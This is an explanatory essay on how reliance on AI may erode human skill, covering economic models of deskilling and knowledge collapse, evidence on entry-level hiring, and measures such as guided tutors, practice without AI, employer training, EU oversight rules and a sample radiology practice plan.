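None of this evidence settles what happens to a generation that learns with AI from the start. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that none of the main experiments tested, after a delay, whether people could catch AI's mistakes, which they need to be able to do to stay in charge. Shen and Tamkin came closest with their questions about faulty code, on which AI users fell furthest behind the other participants.

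A school can choose a guided tutor, but most people use an ordinary chatbot that gives the answer on request. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants could ask for hints, but most asked for the answer.

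## Why people and employers may let skill decline knowingly

The Finnish accountants lost their skill because nobody noticed the decline. But people may also see a decline coming and accept it, because AI helps immediately while skill fades over years. Employers have even less reason to prevent it if they get the extra output and somebody else bears the loss. Economists have recently built several models of these choices, which can show when sensible, well-informed people would let their skill decline, though not whether it is actually declining.

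### A loss worth accepting

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a worker who can give any share of a job to AI. The worker's output is

*p* = (1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

The part before the first plus sign is the worker's own contribution, and the rest comes from using AI. The symbols mean:

- *p*: output per year
- *u*: the share of the work that goes to AI, from 0 to 1
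- *S*: the worker's skill, measured as output without AI
- α (alpha): what AI adds no matter who uses it
- β (beta): how much AI's contribution grows with the user's skill
- γ (gamma): how quickly the gains shrink as AI gets more of the work, since people hand over the easiest tasks first

A second equation gives the rate at which skill changes over time:

d*S*/d*t* = κ*S̄*(1 − *u*) − κ*S*

Here *S̄* is the highest skill the worker could reach, and κ (kappa) is the speed at which people learn and forget. Skill moves towards *S̄*(1 − *u*), so someone who gives half of the work to AI ends up with half of their potential skill. The discount rate δ (delta) measures impatience. At δ = 0.1, output a year from now counts for about a tenth less than output today.

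Suppose that β = 1, so AI helps beginners and experts equally, as a translation program might. Let α, γ and *S̄* also be 1, with κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The worker starts fully skilled and produces 1 a year without AI. Output with AI simplifies to *S* + *u* − *u*², so a worker who cared only about current output would give AI half of the job and produce 1.25. But at these settings, a worker who gave AI the whole job for a year would lose skill worth 0.75 in later output. A worker who takes this loss into account gives AI only an eighth of the job (*u* = 0.125).

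Output then jumps to 1.109. As skill declines from 1 towards 0.875, output falls below its old level after about seven years and settles at 0.984. The worker knows this in advance and uses AI anyway, because the early gains outweigh the later shortfall. The discounted total is 10.16 with AI and 10 without it. Stopping after seven years is not worthwhile either, because output would drop at once to about 0.89 and skill would take another 2.3 years to recover half of its loss.

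This happens only if AI is moderately good, with α between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range, the worker doesn't use AI at all, and above it, the gains permanently make up for the lost skill. At α = 1.5, for example, output settles at 1.047, but skill falls to 0.625. Caosun and Aral count this as a good outcome. It is good for output, but the worker is now much less able to work without AI.

### When a manager decides

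Workers often don't choose how much they use AI. A manager may require it, or set targets that nobody can meet without it. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay about three years, and 0.1 for a worker planning a ten-year career. The table applies both rates to the example above.

| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work given to AI | 0% | 12.5% | 26% |
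| Output at first | 1 | 1.109 | 1.193 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 7 | 4.5 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.738 |
| Discounted total, at the worker's rate | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

AI raises the total by about 7% by the manager's reckoning. The worker ends up slightly worse off than without AI, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. Under the manager's policy, output doesn't fall below its old level until after the manager expects to have left.

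The worker loses only about 0.3% here, but the calculation assumes the worker receives the full value of what he or she produces. The loss is larger if the firm keeps the early gains and the worker is left with less skill. Caosun and Aral also add to the model the value that skill may have outside the job, for instance in finding another one. In the example, if skill is worth more than a sixth as much outside the job as in it, even a manager as patient as the worker will choose a level of AI use that leaves the worker worse off.

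There is good evidence that managers think short-term. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Neglecting staff skill is similar because it costs the company nothing in the current quarter.

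### Why novices and experts may diverge

When β is above 1, skilled workers gain most from AI. They use it more, lose some skill and then use it less, so workers with the same potential end up equally skilled. When β is below 1, novices gain most. They use AI heavily, learn less and come to need it more, while experts use it sparingly and keep improving. If this effect is strong enough, the skill gap between the two groups never closes.

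Caosun and Aral illustrate this with an AI that does a fair amount by itself (α = 2.5) but adds little to an expert's work (β = 0.3), in a job where full skill is 5 and takes about a decade to build. Workers who start with skill below about 1.67 lose all of it, and those who start above that reach 5. But the formulas give this threshold only if whoever decides places no value on future skill. At the discount rate of 0.1 they state for the example, a complete novice who learned without AI would have a discounted total of 25, compared with 15 for one who always relied on it, so a patient novice would choose to learn.

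A manager with a three-year horizon would instead choose full reliance on AI. At a discount rate of 0.33, full reliance is worth about 4.5 and learning only 3.5, because most of the benefit of learning comes too late. The novice then loses 10 of a possible 25, far more than the fully trained worker lost in the earlier example. Even a patient novice would stop learning if AI became good enough by itself. If α rises to 4, full reliance is worth 30 to the novice, although an expert still does better without AI.

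### What the model depends on

Nobody has measured α or β for a real job. Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill, which rules out learning from AI, as the Go professionals and some students did. They acknowledge this limitation, and that people may also gain new skills from working with AI.

The danger that people will knowingly let a skill decline is greater when the skill fades slowly, because a fast loss is harder to ignore. In the large review of physical procedures, people without practice lost accuracy at a rate that corresponds to a κ of about 1.3. At that rate, the worker in the first example would give AI less than 4% of the job.

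Caosun and Aral argue that raising awareness won't prevent skill loss, because a fully informed person may still accept it. That is true, but awareness still helps a great deal in their model. A worker who didn't know about the loss would give AI half of the job, and output would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.984. Most of the possible damage in the example therefore comes from ignorance. Since people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, ignorance may be the more common problem.

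### When everybody learns less

A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system. If she posts the solution, many others benefit but she gains almost nothing, so she and her manager have little reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to use AI instead.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn gain both, and some of the general knowledge reaches everyone else. When AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations, they make less effort because they no longer need to, so shared knowledge grows more slowly. Existing knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.

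Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is high when people's general picture of the world is accurate. With simplified symbols, its level in the next period, *X′*, is given by

1/*X′* = 1/(*X* + *K*) + *D*

where *K* is what people's effort adds and *D* is how much the world changes. Suppose *X* and *K* are both 2 and *D* is 0.25. Then 1/*X′* = 1/4 + 1/4, so shared knowledge stays at 2. If AI halves what people add, shared knowledge drops to about 1.71 in the next period and would eventually settle at 1.56. But effort then falls further, because specific facts are less useful to people who know less in general. The result depends on how sharply people react.

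If people react sharply enough, shared knowledge has a tipping point below which knowledge and effort shrink together towards zero. Above it, people keep learning enough to maintain shared knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy shared knowledge collapses no matter how much there was at the start. Even where people react less sharply, better AI reduces shared knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a "sweet spot" at which AI is accurate enough to help people but not so accurate that it discourages them from learning.

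Other researchers have reached related results using different methods. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who each gain from using AI but whose AI-generated material makes later AI worse. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could copy from an AI that had learned from it. Copying brought no lasting benefit overall, because somebody still had to find out what had changed in the world. This problem disappeared when people could learn something for themselves after what they had copied failed.

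### How likely a collapse is

The tipping point exists only if effort falls by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. A 10% cut in the reward would then reduce effort by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured this response, and that it probably varies a lot. Doctors have to train for years regardless of what AI can do, while someone fixing a spreadsheet doesn't. Most estimates suggest that a 1% cut in pay changes working hours by less than 1%. Effort to learn may respond more strongly, but the response would have to be more than four times as large for the tipping point to exist.

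A total collapse also requires that specific advice be useless to anyone without general knowledge. This may be true for a doctor choosing a treatment, but a driver can follow a satnav without knowing the city. Users need to know even less when an agent carries out the decision for them.

In the main version of the model, only people produce general knowledge. That assumption already looked doubtful in February, since AI had predicted the structures of a great many proteins, and it looks more doubtful after the autumn's mathematical discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI adds knowledge. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. A proof that an AI publishes adds to recorded knowledge, but it doesn't make people better at judging AI's work unless some of them study it.

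The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In a study cited by Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that questions there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and later shared the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi suggest a more telling test. If the model is right, public sharing should shrink most where AI is accurate and people learn only to get a job done, and much less where licences or professional reputation keep them learning.

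### Less accurate AI, or better sharing

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator make AI's personal advice less accurate, in two phases. It would first suppress the advice entirely, until people had rebuilt enough shared knowledge to be safely above the tipping point. It would then allow the advice again but permanently cap its accuracy. If shared knowledge were high enough to begin with, the regulator could skip the first phase.

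Kallel and El Louadi consider capping AI accuracy politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that required it would fall behind others. Accuracy also has too many aspects for inspectors to verify easily, though rules for a single profession might work. A cap is morally difficult too, because less accurate medical advice would harm patients today for an unproven benefit to other people.

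The other proposal, to share people's knowledge more widely, always makes people better off in the model, because each person's effort then helps more people and general knowledge makes further effort worthwhile. AI could help, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into clear public instructions. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will provide this wider sharing, because they reward private predictions more than the work of checking and explaining what is true. He wants universities and public agencies to reward that work directly.

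In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out old people. Everyone in it works for a single period and learns for the same reason, so nobody has decades of experience or makes teaching their main task. In real societies, older experts teach, write textbooks and correct mistakes, and they still have reasons to do so when AI advises beginners. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help and experience made long human childhoods possible, according to some anthropologists.

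The possibility that a few experts keep learning is a strong objection to the prediction of total collapse. In the numerical example, if everyone else stops learning but these experts keep adding 0.1 per period, a twentieth of the original contribution, shared knowledge settles at about 0.58. That is well below 2, but far from zero. However, today's older experts were once beginners, and somebody has to train their successors.

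### The junior work that pays for training

Employers have long had a reason not to train people. A firm that pays to teach a general skill may lose the worker to a competitor that paid nothing for the training. This problem is associated with the economist Gary Becker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains the usual solution, which is to have juniors do useful work while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, and the associate learns what a good contract looks like by reviewing them. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses its main reason to hire the associate.

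*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines when such arrangements survive. Rayo describes "a race between the two" effects of AI (quoted in Kellogg Insight, 2026). AI makes a beginner's labour less valuable, but it can make a trained expert more valuable, which gives firms more to gain from training one. Garicano and Rayo compare what a trained graduate produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If the graduate produces more than about 2.72 times as much (the constant *e*), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If AI alone did work worth $50,000 a year, the graduate would have to produce about $136,000. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further improvements in AI could end it.

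A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In both versions, the ratio falls when AI gets better at working alone without making experts more productive. The beginner can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. Where students can borrow, or the state pays for training, an apprenticeship can survive even if the apprentice's work is worth little.

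*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation can do harm even if every novice still finds a job. In the model, novices learn by working beside an expert and eventually become as good as that expert. Each expert needs several novices, so the best experts can train most of the next generation. When AI takes over part of the novices' work, the best experts hire fewer novices, and the others learn from weaker experts.

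In Ide's main example, each working expert employs 1.7 novices, so the top 59% of experts train everyone. After automation, each needs only 1.2, so the top 83% do the training. Output rises by 68% at first, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts are working. But skill improves more slowly from one generation to the next, and after three generations output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new automation. The best experts have no reason to prevent this, because novices can't pay them to keep the training places that disappear.

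The size of the jump and the timing of the reversal come from numbers Ide chose for illustration. The direction can also change. Experts may train more novices than before if AI saves them so much time that they take on more projects, or if new kinds of junior work appear.

There is some evidence that whom beginners work with matters. Emanuel and colleagues (2026), cited by Ide, found that young software engineers got more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues. Research by Oyer, also cited by Ide, showed that economists who finished their training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Neither study concerned AI, but both support the assumption that a worse start has lasting effects.

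### Whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring

The most discussed data come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* ("Is the fall in entry-level hiring due to AI or the economy?") (Lee, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Both figures are relative, so part of the gap may come from growth in less exposed occupations.

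The pattern in South Korea is similar. Lee cites the Bank of Korea's estimate that young people lost 285,000 jobs between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. In the same industries, people in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs. South Korea's shrinking youth population can't be the whole explanation, because the share of 15- to 29-year-olds in work fell by a percentage point in the year to August 2026.

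American employers are also hiring fewer office workers in general. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, mostly because firms did not hire. They say AI may be part of the reason. EconoTimes' *Companies Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* reports that over the past year employers advertised more openings for experienced workers and fewer for newcomers.

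NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent about 450 job applications in a year, had about 19 interviews and received no offers. Many graduates blame AI, but the economists NPR consulted were less sure.

The main reason for doubt is that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis reported by Lee. Interest rates were rising that year, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. But if these were the whole cause, experienced workers in the same occupations should have suffered too, unless firms cut junior jobs first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap between junior and experienced workers after excluding technology firms and adjusting for events that affected a whole company.

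Comparisons between firms suggest a larger role for AI. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, but found no effect on senior employment. But firms that adopt AI may already have been planning to hire fewer juniors. Other results Ide cites are mixed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread use of chatbots but little effect on earnings, and in Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young office workers but helped young production workers.

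AI has probably contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring, since the gap between young and experienced workers is widest where AI can do the work, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from the economy's. How the fall affects skill is also unclear, because none of these studies tracked where the young people who missed out on a first job went instead, who trained them there, or how good they became.

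## What keeps people capable

Nearly every measure for keeping people skilled gets them to do some of the work themselves. Designers can build assistants that leave room for this, individuals can make it a habit, employers can set aside time for it, and schools and governments can require it. Researchers have mostly tested assistant designs, since they can try one on volunteers in an hour. There is much less evidence about measures that take years to work.

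### Tutors that hold back the answer

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a study mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. The learner then practises the step that an ordinary chatbot would do for them. The best evidence for this design is still Bastani and colleagues' study, in which a guided tutor avoided the harm done by the open chatbot but did not improve exam results.

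Such a tutor has to judge how much to help, a problem that *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls the "assistance dilemma". Too much help deprives the learner of practice, while too little may lead a learner to give up, especially a weaker one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of school English lessons which found that withholding answers can discourage less proficient pupils and make them rely on the system more.

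They also cite evidence that users get around these restrictions when they can. A student who wants the answer can turn study mode off or open another chatbot, so a guided tutor probably works best where a teacher controls which tools students can use. A company would risk losing customers if it made its ordinary assistant equally strict or capped the accuracy of its advice.

Liu and colleagues expect measures like these to help only "at the margins", because people will still be tempted to ask AI for the answer. They want developers to build AI that improves what people can do without it. But developers would then have to find out how well users manage alone, which they can't learn from ordinary chats.

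### Answering before the AI does

Another design gives people the AI's answer but makes them think first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 people who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's advice at once. Three other groups saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting, or clicking to request it. These groups followed wrong advice less often, but people liked the most helpful designs least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

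AI agents often show users a plan before they start work, which gives people a chance to overrule them early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Users thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a key step changed. Doing both exercises may have been no better than doing one, or even worse. Designers therefore can't assume that adding more questions will help, or that users will know which ones work.

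Both experiments dealt with complacency. They did not test whether people became more skilled, which is a separate question, though someone who answers first does get some practice.

Making people start alone also has a drawback when they are in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about a local pollution problem and asked them to write an essay recommending a decision. The researchers varied how long people had and when they could use a chatbot. Essays with more valid arguments scored higher.

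| When people could use AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start clearly did better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about a point higher, but the differences between these groups could all be due to chance. Those who got AI at the end of the 30 minutes made about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Someone with enough time can therefore do well by writing a draft alone and then asking AI what the draft leaves out. Many office workers don't have that time, so requiring them to always start alone would make some of their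 work worse.

### Showing people how they use AI

Maier and colleagues tried to change what people chose to ask an AI assistant for, without restricting what they could ask. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. They randomly assigned people to five groups. One group had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only if asked.

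After each practice problem, people in two of these groups received a short AI-written note. It described how they had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The notes never included advice on how much help to ask for. Two groups, one of which also received the notes, earned points for correct answers. An answer was worth 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

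| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score in practice | Score alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved unaided scores (odds ratio 1.51). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. These ratios describe the change for a given person, which makes the effects look larger than the differences between group averages. The two groups with feedback solved about 65% of the test problems, and the two AI groups without it solved about 60%.

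People who practised without AI also scored 65%, so the feedback brought AI users up to their level but not beyond it. Using AI may not have lowered scores in the first place, because the 3-point gap between the AI-only and no-AI groups could easily be chance.

The points had no clear effect on either outcome. They led people to consult the assistant less often, but when they did, they still mostly asked for full answers. The feedback mainly made people less likely to ask for full answers repeatedly. After asking for one, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with the feedback, compared with 70% without it.

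The evidence for the feedback is promising but thin. Maier and colleagues said in advance that they would test only for the improvements they expected, which makes it easier to pass the usual threshold. The ordinary 95% ranges run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for unaided scores, so both results would narrowly fail a test that also checked for harm. People took the final test straight after practising, and nobody knows whether they would still read such notes after three months.

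Feedback places little burden on users, and Maier and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants could provide it by default. A chatbot might tell a student that it has solved five similar calculus problems for her this week, always doing the hardest step, and offer a few exercises on that step. But at work, a manager could use the same record to see who relies on AI most. Employees would have good reason to object unless only they could see their own records.

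Requiring people to ask for the full answer may itself have helped. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas most AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly asked for answers. But every assistant in this experiment had the requirement, so the results can't show how much it contributed.

### What individuals can do

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral" in which people are most tempted to use AI for tasks they haven't mastered, because learning is hard, and then lose what little skill they had. He tries to master a task before handing it to AI, and to avoid using agents as black boxes that take a request and return a result. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. If he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he takes it as a sign that he has given too much to AI.

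Of the usual advice, trying a problem before asking AI has the best causal support. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues in which AI explanations of maths problems helped people most on a later test if they had first attempted the practice problems alone. They also cite Qin and colleagues, who found that people had more original story ideas when they could use AI only in the second half of the task. These results cover learning and originality, so they support the habit more broadly than the essays do. Students also seem to find the idea plausible. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 90% of students in two courses thought the timing of their AI use made at least some difference, though this is only their opinion.

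Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues also found that explanations could teach people more than answers alone, which gives some causal support for asking for an explanation instead of an answer. People in other experiments who asked for hints or explanations also scored better, but this is weaker evidence because they chose for themselves what to ask for.

Narayanan's advice to master a task before using AI for it is a personal rule, and none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence comes from calculators, which did little harm in schools that also taught arithmetic. The advice makes sense for skills people will need to check the AI's work. Applying it to everything would waste time, since a visitor to Tokyo doesn't need to master Japanese before using an app to order dinner.

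The main weakness of personal advice is that it appeals most to people who need it least. In the fractions experiment, people who were less confident or less fond of hard thinking asked for full answers more often and scored lower afterwards. Many people also don't have the choice, since someone who answers customers' calls against a target can't spend ten hours a week learning, as a professor can.

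### What employers can do

Airlines are the usual model for maintaining skills at work. Pilots regularly train and take tests in simulators, and regulators also encourage them to practise on ordinary flights. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual flying errors, urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Three years later, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots did so.

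No published study appears to compare airlines that followed this guidance with airlines that didn't, so the guidance hasn't been shown to work. The best support for it is that pilots who had recently flown by hand flew more accurately in the simulator studies. The guidance may also focus on the wrong skill, since the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble navigating than flying by hand. The office equivalent would be having lawyers practise typing out contracts but not spotting missing clauses.

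Other experiments do support regular practice. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system in a simulated cockpit, and briefly returned control to some of them partway through. Those people later caught more of the automation's failures. In a randomised trial by Anderson and colleagues (2019), hospital staff practised resuscitation on a dummy at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% for every three months and 15% for once a year. Resuscitation is mostly a physical skill, so the best interval for reading scans or reviewing code could be quite different.

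Regular tests can show whether practice is working. Readers in Britain's breast screening programme already examine sets of difficult scans with known answers and compare their results with their colleagues'. A test like this could have warned the Finnish accounting firm long before it gave up its software. But if managers punish low scores, employees will prepare for the test instead of showing how they normally work.

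All this takes paid time, and a manager who expects to leave in three years has little reason to spend it. A more serious objection is that someone else may suffer while employees practise. A doctor working without AI may miss a tumour that it would have found. Hospitals can largely avoid this by having doctors record their own finding before looking at the AI's. The patient still benefits from both, and the hospital pays only for the extra minutes. A software team can similarly have a programmer look for the cause of a fault before an agent does, except when customers are waiting for the repair.

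Employers can also keep some work for juniors that AI could do more cheaply. A law firm might still give a first-year associate ten contracts a month to review alone, then have a senior lawyer go over the results with them. Beginners need this practice most, but it is the hardest of these measures to fund because clients won't pay for slower work. No trial has tested whether such protected tasks produce better lawyers or programmers. The experiments with learners suggest that the tasks would help if the senior lawyer gives feedback, but might help little without it.

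### What schools and governments can do

An exam taken without AI shows what a student can do alone, which homework no longer does. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment in a course on mathematical proofs, in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjustment for earlier scores. On the next exam, without AI, the first group scored about 2.5 points lower after a similar adjustment, though this difference could be due to chance.

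Tests also improve memory. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students who read a passage once and then tried three times to recall it remembered 61% of it a week later, while students who read it four times remembered 40%. Frequent short tests without AI could therefore preserve some knowledge as well as measure it.

Supervised exams are a poor way to assess long projects, and oral exams take a lot of teachers' time. Students may also object that they will always have AI at work. Schools could respond by setting two exams, one without AI and one in which students find the mistakes in an AI's work. The second would test the skill they will need to supervise AI.

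Some governments are putting AI into schools faster than researchers can study the results. In September 2025, Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap, which set out to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and their teachers access to AI tools and training. Training teachers first is sensible, but when nearly every school joins at once, researchers have few similar pupils outside the programme to compare with those in it. A country could solve this by choosing at random which schools start a year earlier. Hurrying also carries a political risk. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, and parliament took away their official status that August after complaints from teachers and parents.

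Governments can also make employers pay for training, so that firms that train people no longer lose out to firms that don't. The results depend heavily on how the scheme is designed. Britain introduced a levy on large employers in 2017 to fund apprenticeships, and the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the following school year. Employers also spent much of the money training staff they already had.

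### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee "high-risk" AI, such as a system that ranks job applicants. Companies that make such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also help these people stay aware of their tendency to rely on AI too much. Organisations that use the system must put it in the charge of people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

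None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

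The July law weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Companies originally had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small firms. Under an earlier draft from the Council of the EU, governments and the European Commission would only have encouraged companies to provide AI literacy training.

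AI literacy is useful, but it differs from the skill people may lose. A radiologist could understand perfectly how an AI works and still be unable to read a scan without it. The oversight rules come closer to protecting that skill, because someone who can't do a task may not be competent to supervise it. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test supervisors without the AI. A regulator could ask for such tests as evidence of competence, at least where an undetected error could kill someone. Without them, a company could comply by appointing a well-trained supervisor whose skill then slowly fades.

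### A plan for one hospital department

Suppose a radiology department uses AI to find blood clots on lung scans, put urgent scans first, measure growths and draft reports. The department has 12† radiologists, who each work 1,680† hours a year. A † marks each number assumed for this example.

The department asks what would happen if each skill faded. A radiologist who can't find a clot alone can't tell when the AI has missed one, so every radiologist has to keep that skill. If the system fails, somebody must decide which scans are urgent, but the team can do this together. Trainees need to measure some growths by hand to learn to find the edges. Radiologists can forget the standard wording of reports, because anyone who understands a scan can still describe it. Before deciding which skills to keep, the department also consults patients' representatives.

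| Skill | Decision | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clots | Every radiologist keeps it | 2† hours a month | Twice† a year, with and without AI |
| Putting urgent scans first | The team keeps it | Two† drills a year with the AI off | Whether the team reads every urgent scan within an hour† |
| Measuring growths | Trainees learn it before they use AI | Their first 100† growths by hand | Comparison with a supervisor's measurements |
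| Standard report wording | Let it fade | None | None |

Nobody knows how fast radiologists lose the ability to find clots, so the department uses a figure from research on physical procedures, where people without practice lost half their gains in accuracy in 6.5† months. At that rate, a radiologist who stopped completely would lose about 10% of those gains in one month, 27% in three and 47% in six. The department decides it can accept a loss of 10%†, so it schedules practice every month. This is probably cautious, because experienced radiologists who use AI still look at scans every day.

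During practice, each radiologist reads ordinary scans alone and records a finding before seeing the AI's. Practice excludes emergencies, because reading alone first can do harm when time is short. Practice takes 24 hours a year, and two tests of three† hours each take another six, for a total of 1.8% of each radiologist's working time. The added time is less than that, because the practice scans are part of the normal workload.

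The first half of each test measures whether radiologists can still find clots without AI. They examine 60† recorded scans, 40† of which show a clot. The second half measures whether they catch the AI's mistakes. They examine another 60† scans with the AI's findings displayed, and the AI is wrong on 12† of them. A radiologist who does well on the first half and badly on the second has probably become complacent.

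The department shouldn't read too much into one person's score. A radiologist who normally finds 85%† of clots could score from about 74% to 96% on 40 scans by luck. The average for all 12 is much steadier. If nobody's skill had changed, it would usually change by less than 4.5 points between two equally hard tests. The department therefore gives individual scores only to the radiologists themselves, and doubles the practice time if the average falls by more than five† points.

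If the average holds steady for two† years, the department could randomly choose half of the radiologists to practise every two† months instead. If those who kept practising monthly later did better, that would suggest monthly practice was worth the time. With only 12 people, the department would need to repeat the comparison with other hospitals to be sure.
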